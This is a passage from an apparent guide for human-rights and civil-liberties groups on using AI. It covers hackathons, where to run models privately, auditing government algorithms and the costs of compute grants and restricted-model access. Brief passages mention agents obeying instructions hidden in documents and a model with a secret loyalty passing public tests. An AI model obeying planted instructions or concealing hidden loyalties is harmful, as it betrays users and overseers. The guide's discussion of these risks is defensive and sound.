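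At the first hackathon, in Austin, eight activists told developers what they needed, and the teams built eight tools in 28 hours. Anna Chekhovich, of the late Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, led a team that built a tool for investigators. It extracts people, companies, addresses and accounts from documents in several languages and maps the links between them, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the AI Hack for Freedom Hackathon Winners* (2026). An investigator would need to check each link, because two people with the same name can look like one person on such a map.

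Eight activists went from Agent Camp to a second hackathon in Nashville, where they wrote quite a bit of the software themselves. The Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026) credits better AI tools for this. But the activists had just had several days of training, so it isn't clear how much the tools helped and how much the training did.

The judging criteria changed too. In Austin the judges considered whether anyone outside the team had adopted the tool, but in Nashville they looked at the scale of the problem, the use of AI and the technical quality. It is a pity that they dropped adoption, because it is the best early sign that a prototype is worth maintaining. One of the Nashville winners, a learning app for Afghan girls, was still in testing when it won.

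#### From prototype to finished tool

Enclave, which also began in Austin, is for advocates who try to get political prisoners released. Berta Valle, a human-rights defender from Nicaragua, came up with the idea. Advocates upload a prisoner's case file, and an AI model analyses it and answers questions about it. The model runs on hardware intended to keep the file's contents private.

Enclave was not one of the three winners in Austin, but the World Liberty Congress, a pro-democracy organisation, continued to develop it. In May the Human Rights Foundation awarded a grant to finish the tool and encourage people to use it, according to its announcement, *HRF's AI Fund Supports 10 Innovative Projects* (2026). The tool therefore still needed money and further work four months after the hackathon. In the announcement, the foundation predicts faster casework but doesn't give the number of users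 or cases.

The Enclave grant was one of ten that month. The foundation had awarded eight others in November, listed in the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* (2025). Neither announcement gives the amounts. Most of the grants went to people who build tools or teach:

- Maple AI, an encrypted AI assistant, received a grant in each round.
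- The Bridge Project helps activists turn vibe-coded prototypes into reliable software.
- Gen AI trains people living under authoritarian governments, especially women and the young.
- Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor uses AI to find evidence of protests before censors remove it.

The last of these has the clearest record of use, with more than 14,000 cases of dissent logged since June 2022. The foundation also still funds research on repression, including work by the group Human Rights in China on state surveillance.

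#### Independent accounts

Most published results come from the Human Rights Foundation itself, and they count what people made. For example, *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #10* (2026) reports that participants built more than 100 websites in two days at the foundation's Oslo conference, but not how many of the sites are still maintained. Ross's *Building Zuka*, an account of one Nashville prototype, is not independent either, because Ross helped build the prototype.

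The best outside account of the September hackathon in Washington is *From human rights to mathematical research* (McLaughlin, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Ten activists worked with developers for two days. The Tibetan activist Chemi Lhamo's team was building a tool to store protest videos on a secure server, so that they would survive the loss of a phone. The report confirms that activists brought real problems to the event, but the tool was unfinished, so nobody could yet say whether it worked. A later report, *Human rights activists look to harness AI for the greater good* (McLaughlin, 2026), describes activists at a hackathon struggling with their mistrust of AI.

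### Choosing where the model runs

A question typed into a chatbot usually goes to someone else's computer. The group can choose which computer, and that choice determines who can read the text.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the text | Quality | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the servers of the company that sells it | The company, and anyone who can compel it to hand over data or break into its systems | Best available | Very little |
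| On the group's own computer, using an open-weight model | Anyone who gets into that computer | Limited by the computer's memory | Someone has to choose, install, update and secure it |
| In a trusted execution environment, usually with an open-weight model | Nobody else, unless the hardware or software fails | Often better than a laptop can manage | Little with a ready-made service, a lot to build |

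#### A company's hosted model

With a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the user's device encrypts the text before sending it, and the company's server decrypts it so that the model can process it. This protects the text from eavesdroppers on the network but not from the company, which may store it or have to give it to a government. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* suggests typing only what you would be willing to see in a newspaper. A contract may limit how long the company keeps the text, but the group has to trust the company to follow it.

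Some activists send their questions through a proxy, a service that mixes questions from many people before passing them on. This makes it harder to tell who asked a question, but the AI company can still read it, including any client's name it contains.

#### An open-weight model on the group's computer

A downloaded open-weight model can run offline, so the text never has to leave the machine. The remaining danger is that a thief could steal the machine, the police could seize it or spyware could infect it.

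The main drawback of running models on personal devices is lower quality, because larger models need more memory. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops, but one with 400 billion takes up about 200 gigabytes and doesn't. The Human Rights Foundation argues that the latest open-weight models are all any activist needs, but it also says that personal devices can't run models as intelligent as the best hosted ones. These statements seem to conflict, but part of the explanation is that the strongest open-weight models are too large for most people's computers.

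#### A trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's hardware that hides data from the company operating the server. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The hardware sends the user's app a signed statement identifying the software inside the protected area.
2. The app checks that this is the software it expects, and stops if it isn't.
3. The app encrypts the question so that only the protected area can decrypt it.
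4. The software inside decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

The Human Rights Foundation compares this to the messaging service Signal, whose servers pass on messages without being able to read them. But a Signal message stays encrypted until it reaches the recipient's phone, whereas the server has to decrypt a question before a model can answer it. The user therefore has to trust the hardware's maker and the software in the protected area, and a flaw in the hardware or software could expose the text.

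Since May 2026, activists using Finite's system have been able to choose between a leading company's model and a private model running in a trusted execution environment. Ready-made private services such as Maple AI work much like an ordinary chatbot. Building one is much harder, and the foundation gave one of its May grants to a project that aims to make it simpler.

#### Matching the model to the material

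The invented group campaigning against police facial recognition could use all three. Published contracts can go to a hosted model, because a leak would do no harm. Interviews with people whom the system wrongly flagged should stay on the group's own computer. To check whether the local model is accurate enough, the researcher could write ten invented interviews and give them to both models, so that no real person is at risk. If the local model makes too many mistakes, the group could consider a trusted execution environment.

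Agents need stricter limits, because they can open files, send messages and run programs. They can also follow instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page. The Human Rights Foundation advises running an agent on a separate device with nothing sensitive on it, and giving the agent only the permissions the task requires. A participant in a CIVICUS focus group suggested asking whether a junior member of staff would get the same access.

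The Human Rights Foundation also encourages groups to adopt an "organizational brain", an idea that Jack Dorsey and colleagues pioneered at the payments company Block. An AI system would draw on transcripts of staff meetings, weekly updates and internal messages, so that leaders could ask it for a donor report or a summary of the group's work. This could save days of work, but it would put the records a hostile government might want in one place. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the foundation's advice on agents. A group at risk of a raid or a hack should limit the system to material it has already published.

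### Investigating governments' AI systems

Some groups need to investigate AI as well as use it. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) explains how to do this for systems that governments use, such as software that looks for benefit fraud. Its method has six main steps:

1. Find out which systems exist, whom they affect and whether a local group is already investigating.
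2. Agree with the people affected on what should change.
3. Request technical documents, impact assessments and examples of the system's inputs and outputs, and search tenders and job advertisements for details about the supplier.
4. Interview people about what happened to them, and identify which of their rights are at stake.
5. Test the system as far as the available access allows.
6. Take the findings to regulators, courts, politicians or the public.

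Amnesty includes a template for freedom-of-information requests but recommends splitting it up, because an agency may refuse a long request as too much work. In some countries, making a request can be dangerous because the authorities learn from it that someone is investigating.

#### The Swedish case

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet studied an algorithm that Sweden's social insurance agency used to select people for fraud investigations. They worked from data on its results. For this kind of test, investigators need to know how often the system flags people in each group and how often those flags are correct. They also need a comparison, such as people the agency chose at random. Without one, the agency can argue that the groups it flags most often break the rules more.

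The journalists found that the algorithm disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. Sweden's data-protection authority opened an investigation after they published, and Amnesty International reports that this led to the system's closure. The case shows that a group can challenge an algorithm without seeing its code if it can get good data on the outcomes.

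#### Choosing a test of fairness

Investigators also have to decide what counts as unfair, and reasonable tests can give different answers. In this invented example, an agency checks 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who broke the rules | 200 | 100 |
| People flagged | 200 | 100 |
| People flagged correctly | 120 | 60 |
| People flagged wrongly | 80 | 40 |
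| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 10% | 4.4% |

The agency could truthfully say that its flags are equally accurate for both groups, even though an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. In 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals more often than white defendants, and the company that made it objected to that measure. A civil-society group should choose its measure before it sees the results and explain why the kind of error it measures matters most.

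A language model can write the code for these calculations, but someone who knows statistics should redo at least one by hand. Amnesty says most audits need some expertise in statistics, machine learning and programming, and suggests that groups without it find a partner. The toolkit is less useful for estimating the chance of success, because most of its examples are investigations that produced results. Amnesty does warn, though, that some projects fail after a lot of work.

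### Do groups fall behind without AI?

Democracy movements have become less able to challenge autocratic governments. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025), which summarises a December 2024 workshop, argues that slow adoption of AI may be making this worse. It suggests that movements could use AI for costly work such as background research and mapping who holds power, but acknowledges that the effect on their success is uncertain. The Human Rights Foundation similarly argues that dissidents may gain more than rulers from a cheap AI agent, because rulers already employ investigators, designers and public-relations firms, while dissidents usually can't.

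Governments also benefit from low-cost AI labour. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes an operation that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. People whom Anthropic suspected of links to the Chinese state had used Claude to compile dossiers on religious leaders, Tibetan organisations and others. Activists can publish a better dossier, but governments can also use one to arrest people. Adopting AI therefore may not narrow the gap between activists and governments, even if it makes every activist more productive.

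#### Surveillance

Human Rights in China responded to the operation by advising activists to be careful about what they share with AI tools. There is no evidence that the operators read other users' conversations with Claude. They gathered information from social media and other sources, so even activists who had never used AI were exposed. The advice is still sensible for information that only a group itself holds. In CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*, an organisation that collects asylum seekers' accounts of racism says it is always afraid that AI could expose them, and it has good reason to keep those accounts off other people's servers.

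#### Error

Mistakes matter less when staff can find them quickly. Checking whether a contract mentions facial recognition takes a minute, but checking a summary of a long interview may take as long as writing one. Errors are also harder to spot when a tool handles local context poorly. A Ugandan organisation that works on gender-based violence told CIVICUS that it keeps AI out of its core programmes for this reason. That seems wise, because a mistake there could put someone in danger.

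#### Dependence on suppliers

An AI company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or stop serving a country, and some people can't become customers because they have no credit card. Groups can depend less on these companies by downloading an open-weight model. A group that prefers hosted models can keep its files and instructions in ordinary formats and try its main tasks on a second company's model every few months.

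#### Values

Some objections to using AI would remain even if the tools were private and accurate. In December 2025, three South Korean organisations published a guide to generative AI that deliberately avoids encouraging its use, according to CADE's *New guide outlines how civil society organisations can approach generative AI responsibly*. Excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea civil society group releases first generative AI guidelines for activists* warn that drafting a statement with AI can skip the internal discussion through which activists learn and organisations decide what they think. A group can keep much of that discussion by agreeing on the argument and writing the first draft itself, then using AI to translate or shorten it.

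The claim that groups will fall behind without AI tools is most convincing for reading and sorting public documents, where a leak does no harm and staff can check the results. It is much weaker for sensitive casework. To measure the benefit for itself, a group could give two researchers the same 200 public records and let only one of them use AI. The researchers would then swap roles on a new set, and the group would compare time and mistakes with and without AI.

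### Making safe habits last

People can learn the rules in a course and still go back to the most convenient chatbot a month later. The CIVICUS survey suggests that awareness often doesn't lead to action. Of all respondents, 56% were concerned about AI's privacy risks, but only 38% of those whose organisations use AI clearly said they consider and try to address ethical and human-rights risks. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure bad habits. CIVICUS thinks limited use of AI and a lack of technical knowledge may explain the gap.

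CIVICUS recommends that groups keep building their digital-security skills. This is reasonable, but it is based on what groups say they need, which doesn't show whether training changes what people do. The results of Agent Camp don't show this either, because they cover what activists built during the following days and not whether they still protected their data months later.

A group can test what staff have learned with two short exercises. In one, staff sort ten invented documents into those they could give to a hosted model and those that must stay on the group's computer. In the other, they look for five mistakes the trainer has planted in an AI-written summary. The trainer should run both on the last day of the course and repeat them with new material after three and six months. On each return visit, the trainer should also check which files the group's agents can open, because people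 may remember a rule and still not follow it.

For a group of 15 people, two one-hour follow-ups would take 30 hours of staff time and cost $1,800 at the $60 an hour used earlier, plus the trainer's fee. The group can also make the safe choice easier, for example by installing a local model on everyone's computer before the course and removing agents' access to shared folders. If people's scores fall after six months, changes like these may help more than repeating the course.

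## Granting compute and access to models

Staff who have learned to use AI tools still need access to models. Everyday tasks often cost so little that a group can pay for them itself, so a funder should first ask whether a compute grant would change anything. A grant is more useful to a group that wants to test several models in bulk or keep a private assistant running all day. Some groups also need an AI company's permission for work it doesn't normally allow, such as examining its model's internals.

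### Matching the grant to the work

Usage credits pay for queries to one company's models. Cloud credits pay for whatever a cloud company sells, including storage and rented processors. A grant of processor time provides hours on particular machines, often at a public supercomputing centre. Deeper access, such as permission to use a version of a model without the usual safeguards, may come with no computing power.

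| Use | What it takes | Suitable support |
|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models for bias or political slant | Thousands of questions to each model | Usage credits with several companies |
| Sorting public documents | Usually a few dollars | The group's own budget |
| Running a private assistant for confidential files | A processor that is on whenever staff are working | Processor time or cloud credits |
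| Testing or retraining an open-weight model | Hours or days on one or more processors | Processor time or cloud credits |
| Finding out why a company's model behaves as it does | A view of its internal workings | Deeper access, by agreement with the company |

Few groups need a grant to have a model read 4,000 pages of police purchasing records. Companies charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. If each page of the records were that long, they would total 10 million tokens. Anthropic charges $1 to read that many with Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, and $80 with Claude Fable 5.2, plus a little for the answers.

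Retraining a model through its developer has become harder. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain some of its models on their own examples. The service no longer accepts new customers, and the retrained models will stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A group that wants to test how easily someone could train a model to favour one politician will probably have to use an open-weight model.

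### What an audit costs

Suppose a group wants to know whether AI models favour some job applicants because of their names. It invents 10,000 applications and writes each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name, which gives 20,000 prompts. It sends every prompt to five models three times, since answers vary, for a total of 300,000 runs. A test for political slant works in much the same way, with matched requests from opposite sides of an argument.

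If each run takes 1,500 tokens, the audit uses 450 million. Companies charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads, so the group also has to estimate the split. The table assumes 1,000 tokens for the application and instructions and 500 for the answer, so each model reads 60 million tokens and writes 30 million. The last column applies the half-price rate that Anthropic offers for work that can wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists this rate.

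| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Standard cost | Cost at half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1,680 | $840 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $420 | $210 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $21 | $10.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $2,100 | $1,050 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $420 | $210 |
| Total | | | $4,641 | $2,320.50 |

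The choice of models affects the cost far more than the discount does. At standard prices, the same 450 million tokens would cost $105 if all five models were priced like Haiku and $10,500 if all were priced like Astra. The OpenAI prices date from September 2026. For its newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI takes 30% off background requests if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it can take up to eight.

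The length of the answers is the least certain part of the estimate. Many models generate hidden reasoning text before answering, and companies bill it as output. If each answer came to 2,000 tokens instead of 500, the half-price total would rise to about $7,300. The group should run 100 prompts first to check the cost.

Staff time costs more than the models. These hours are assumptions, again valued at $60 each:

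| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and try out the prompts | 80 | $4,800 |
| Write and run the code | 40 | $2,400 |
| Check 1,800 answers by hand, at two minutes each | 60 | $3,600 |
| Analyse the results | 60 | $3,600 |
| Write the report and respond to the companies' objections | 60 | $3,600 |
| Total | 300 | $18,000 |

The whole audit costs about $20,300, of which model use accounts for 11%, or 29% if the answers are long. If a funder gives only credits, the group has to find the rest of the money itself.

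Many questions don't need an audit this large. With 1,000 pairs of applications instead of 10,000, the half-price model bill falls to about $230. The margin of error roughly triples but is still small enough to reveal a strong preference. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane estimate in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that a well-known early study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 needed only about $24 of model use, because it probably involved fewer than 10,000 prompts of around 20 tokens each.

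An audit like this tests the models that companies sell to software developers. The public chatbot may add hidden instructions, search results or filters, so it can behave differently. A group that wants to make claims about the chatbot should repeat a few hundred of the prompts in it by hand, if its terms of use allow this.

### Renting processors for an open-weight model

A group can also download an open-weight model and rent processors to run it, commonly Nvidia's H100. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a median price near $3.39 an hour and a range of about $2 to $12. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) reports a median of $1.60 in November 2026, but that figure covers older, cheaper processors as well as the H100.

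If one H100 can generate 1,000 tokens a second when processing many prompts at once, one model's share of the audit, 30 million generated tokens, would take a little over eight hours and cost $28. A larger model might need eight H100s. At the same combined speed, they would cost $226, or $398 at Amazon's rate for capacity booked in advance, which IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists as $5.97 per processor-hour.

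The speed is a guess, and a large model could easily be several times slower. At a tenth of the speed, renting eight processors would cost about $2,260 at the median price. Setting up the model would add $1,200 if it took 20 hours. For a single audit, renting is therefore unlikely to cost less than using a cheap hosted model.

The group may still prefer an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw or quietly change a copy it has downloaded. It can repeat the test two years later, or give the model and prompts to a court's expert. The results apply only to that model, though, so they can't show whether GPT-6 Astra discriminates.

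The main cost of a private assistant is keeping the processor available. At $3.39 an hour, an H100 costs about $6,800 a year if it runs only during 2,000 working hours, and $29,700 if it runs continuously.

A grant can also lose value if rental prices rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% increase in H100 prices as demand for AI surged in 2026. A $10,000 grant buys about 2,950 hours at $3.39 an hour, but about 2,100 after such an increase. A funder can protect the group by promising hours instead of dollars.

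### Public and company schemes

The main American public scheme is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), funded by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, non-profits can apply, as can researchers, teachers, graduate students, public agencies and some small businesses, but applicants need an institutional email address. Reviewers consider proposals every month. The directory lists support ranging from small research allocations to about $3.5 million in cloud resources for the most ambitious projects.

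NAIRR requires all results to be open and publishable. This requirement suits an audit of commercial models but rules out a private assistant that handles asylum seekers' case files.

Civil-society groups can apply, but they may receive little. "Non-profit" also covers research institutes with their own engineers, so non-profits could receive a high share of allocations while rights groups receive a low one. Anyone evaluating the pilot should count the allocations that went to groups with no university partner and no computing staff.

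In Europe, the AI Factories offer time on publicly funded supercomputers, mainly to start-ups, small companies and researchers. A union or civil-liberties association should check whether it qualifies before designing a project that depends on this computing time, and will probably find it easier to apply with a university.

Companies' offers to non-profits are often meant to help run the organisation. Claude for Nonprofits covers tasks such as writing grant applications, reporting to donors and organising volunteers, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches “Claude for Nonprofits”*. That may save staff time, but it doesn't fund scrutiny of AI.

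Anthropic's largest recent gifts of credits have gone to cybersecurity. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced $35 million for organisations that help secure open-source software. The company has also offered $15 million to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for smaller ones, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. With up to $100 million for Project Glasswing, described below, these gifts total up to $150 million. One thousandth of $150 million would pay the model bills for more than 60 audits like the one above.

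In 2025 the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI and human freedom, and FIRE, an American free-speech group, announced a $1 million programme for AI projects that support truth-seeking. This programme is closer to civil-liberties work, and an open test for political slant would be a natural proposal for it.

### Restricted models and Project Glasswing

Some models aren't on sale to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it gave access to organisations that could use the model for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

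Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, one model's share of the audit would cost $5,250, more than three times what it would cost at the standard price for Fable 5.2.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new partners' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Some partners were non-profits, but Anthropic included them as maintainers of widely used code.

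None of the launch partners is a rights group. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether they include one. The closest known case is probably Mozilla, which campaigns on internet policy and hosted the fellowships described earlier. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to secure the Firefox browser and fixed 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla did this as a software maker, and the work gave it no special role in checking how governments or companies use the model.

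#### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't separate the affected users in time, so it turned off both models for everyone, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*.

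Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join but then learned that it could no longer have access. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) cites a report that there were more than 100 of them.

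If an EU agency can lose its place this quickly, a small European charity can't count on keeping one. An auditor halfway through testing Fable 5 on 12 June would have lost access to the model that afternoon. Groups should save every answer as it arrives, with the date and exact model version, so that they still have their completed work if access ends suddenly.

#### Access since October

Anthropic has since replaced this closed list with an application process for security work, the *Cyber Verification Program*. It has three levels of access, all of which include Mythos. Non-profits can apply, and individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive tasks such as analysing malware and investigating attacks. Anthropic aims to answer those applications within two days. Glasswing members have moved to the highest level, where Anthropic reviews applicants together with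 the US government.

A digital-security group that examines spyware on activists' phones might now qualify for the programme, though helping other people probably counts as external use, which needs separate approval. Applicants must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and the rules become stricter on 15 December. Anthropic also usually keeps a record of what users enter, which is a serious drawback for anyone handling an activist's data. The programme relaxes only the safeguards on cybersecurity, so it doesn't help groups that want to study political persuasion or surveillance.

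### Do public schemes strengthen the largest suppliers?

*Democratize AI?* (2021), a submission by AI Now Institute and the research institute Data & Society, argues that public spending on NAIRR would increase the power of large technology companies rather than reduce dependence on them, because the government had no realistic way to build the resource soon except by licensing infrastructure from the companies that already dominated AI. The two institutes wanted the government to consider reducing that power directly, and to give the public more say over whether anyone should build or use a system at all.

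The pilot confirms part of this prediction. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that projects can receive credits from cloud companies. But it also directs researchers to storage at supercomputing centres in Texas and Pittsburgh, so the companies are not the only suppliers.

The objection matters more for larger projects. An audit that spends $2,300 adds almost nothing to a supplier's income, whereas a $3.5 million cloud allocation may shape how a laboratory works for years. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) explains that a public service leaving a cloud company may have to rewrite software, move large datasets and retrain staff. A charity that builds its case database on free credits could face the same work on a smaller scale, but one that uses credits for a single audit and keeps its prompts in an ordinary file can switch suppliers the next day.

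Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, supports public schemes such as NAIRR and the AI Factories but doubts that they are enough. If a public body hands out access to closed models, it becomes the new gatekeeper. If developers publish their models but few people can afford processors, only those who own processors can check the models. Lovén suggests combining public access with open publication by requiring public schemes to provide open-weight models. The argument is theoretical, but it raises a useful question for any scheme about who decides whether a project that criticises the government or a supplier gets compute hours.

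Before the pilot opened, Anderljung and colleagues wrote for the research organisation GovAI that public schemes should offer trained models as well as processors and data. Their strongest evidence is that studying a model costs far less than training one. Google's PaLM model probably cost between $9 million and $17 million to train, while outsiders could study a finished model for less than $100. They estimated that $9.5 million would give each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States five times the computing needed for a paper on bias.

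Under the proposal, NAIRR would offer these models through an interface that lets researchers send questions, retrain a model or study its workings without being able to copy it. NAIRR now offers some trained models, but the hardest part of the proposal was persuading companies to contribute their best ones. Companies can also withdraw access they once sold, as OpenAI did when it ended its fine-tuning service.

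Safeguards against misuse could also hinder auditors. Anderljung and colleagues suggest monitoring for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content. A test for political slant would do the same, so an approved audit would need an exemption. Someone other than the company under test should grant it.

### The case for wider outside access

In 2026 some AI-safety researchers argued that the gap in model access between AI companies' staff and outsiders had become a danger in itself. Companies may keep a model to themselves for months, release it only with strict safeguards, or price it beyond a charity's budget. If AI speeds up research, even a short delay could leave watchdogs with much weaker tools than the companies they are meant to check.

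Another objection concerns who decides on access. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* argues that Anthropic made itself the arbiter of access to a strategically important technology by choosing who could use Mythos. The US government has shared that role since June. Neither has much reason to give access to a critic, and a rights group that investigates surveillance may criticize both.

The main reply is that each organisation with access gives thieves another target, and small charities rarely have strong defences. The same Techzine article on Mozilla describes a report that an unauthorised group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic argues that the risk is highest when people can question a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a finished result, such as corrected code. It has therefore built Mythos into security products that return such results.

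That works for someone who wants safer software, but an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves has to choose the questions and see the raw answers. Supporters of wider access reply that a few outside auditors would add little risk, since far more employees already have access and companies have to guard against rogue employees anyway. Auditors could also work at the company's office or through a monitored connection, so that the model never leaves the company's control.

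Regulators have already accepted part of this argument. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. But the commitment covers only the evaluations the code requires, so it doesn't entitle campaign groups to demand access. In June, Anthropic planned to give safety testers priority in future rounds of Glasswing.

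The case for access to restricted models is strongest for a few technically skilled auditors with good security. Most civil-liberties groups would take on a heavy security burden and learn little that they couldn't learn from public models. Concentration of power is the important exception, because a model with a secret loyalty might behave normally in every public test. Funders could pay one independent laboratory to meet the security requirements and have several rights groups choose what it tests.

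### How compute grants fail

Credits can expire before the group is ready to use them. In the invented campaign against police facial recognition, the staff might wait six months for the police to release documents. If the credits lasted a year from the date of the award, half that time would pass before anyone used them. The funder should let the period start with the first use, or pay the group's bills as they arrive.

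Some groups receive credits that nobody on the staff can use. A funder that offers $10,000 in credits but no staff time will mostly reach groups that already have engineers. Somebody also has to check what the models find. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how easy it is to get a model to report a software problem, and how long it takes people to find out whether the problem is real. A grant for the audit above should therefore include the 300 hours of staff time or a technical partner who can do the work.

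The company's terms of use may forbid the audit. A test of whether a model will pick out likely protesters from private messages can look like an attempt at surveillance, and a test for racism has to include offensive text, so an automated system may block the account halfway through. Before starting, the group should get written permission that describes the tests, allows the group to publish without the company's approval, and names a person who can unblock the account.

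The conflict of interest is greatest when the company that gives the credits is also the one being audited. The company can see the prompts as they arrive, adjust its model before the report comes out, or decline to renew the credits after a bad result. Even if it does none of these, readers will still wonder whether it did. The group can hold back a fifth of its prompts and run them from a separate account just before publication to check whether the results have changed. Better still, it can pay for its own tokens. In the example, testing Anthropic's three models costs $1,060.50 at half price and testing OpenAI's two costs $1,260, so an independent funder could cover both for less than 40 hours of staff time would cost.

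## Paying for capacity without losing independence

A group that buys its own model credits still has to pay the people who use them, and most civil-society groups do that with grants. Foundations that fund work on AI differ in the subjects they support, how long their grants last and how freely a group can spend the money. These terms can affect a group's independence long before it publishes anything.

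### Who pays, and on what terms

The European AI & Society Fund awards Build grants to help groups become stronger over time. In its latest round, it gave 14 groups a total of €1.8 million over two years. The awards it lists run from €77,000 for Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, to €200,000 for Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The average is about €64,000 a year per group, roughly enough for one employee. The grants pay for governance work. Civio will go to court to make public agencies reveal how their algorithms work, and Homo Digitalis will build Greece's first public register of AI systems that the authorities use.

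In a September press release, Humanity AI (2026) describes itself as a $500 million, five-year initiative. Its ten founders are American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The first $18 million consists of $8 million in grants and $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Nine organisations received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which will use the money to press for rules on AI. Another $3 million supports AI Civics, which will host discussions in libraries about how people want their communities to use AI.

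Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offered between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years, but only for American projects on education, work or the arts. The invented group campaigning against police facial recognition would therefore have struggled to qualify. The call also excluded projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools, promote particular tools or do research without community action. The lead organisation had to be a charity under American tax law, so a teachers' union seeking money to negotiate rules on AI in schools would have needed a charity to lead its bid.

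That group might have had a better chance with Longview Philanthropy, which listed mass surveillance and oversight of government AI among its priorities in 2026. Longview offered $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. The group would have had to explain how police surveillance could help a few people gain lasting control, because a case about discrimination alone would have been outside Longview's scope. Longview also offered individuals about three months of funding to move into the field, which helps an organisation only if it then hires them.

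The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, funded 13 projects through its call *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to $4 million. One grant pays the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another pays for a model that forecasts how power could become permanently entrenched.

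The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has given more than any of these calls, but mainly to help groups use AI. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that $40.5 million of the first $50 million went to 208 community groups, an average of about $195,000 each. Most of the remaining $9.5 million went to health organisations. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, few of the 208 groups work mainly on technology, and some are dance companies. The foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) announces a second $50 million for community services, the arts and local media. Programmes inside think tanks and universities can't apply. The foundation doesn't ask for scrutiny of AI companies in the call, but the money is unrestricted, so a legal-aid charity could win a grant for helping people claim benefits and spend some of it challenging a benefits algorithm.

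| Programme | Size of grants | Length | Does it pay for governance work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI & Society Fund, Build | €77,000–€200,000 | Two years | Yes |
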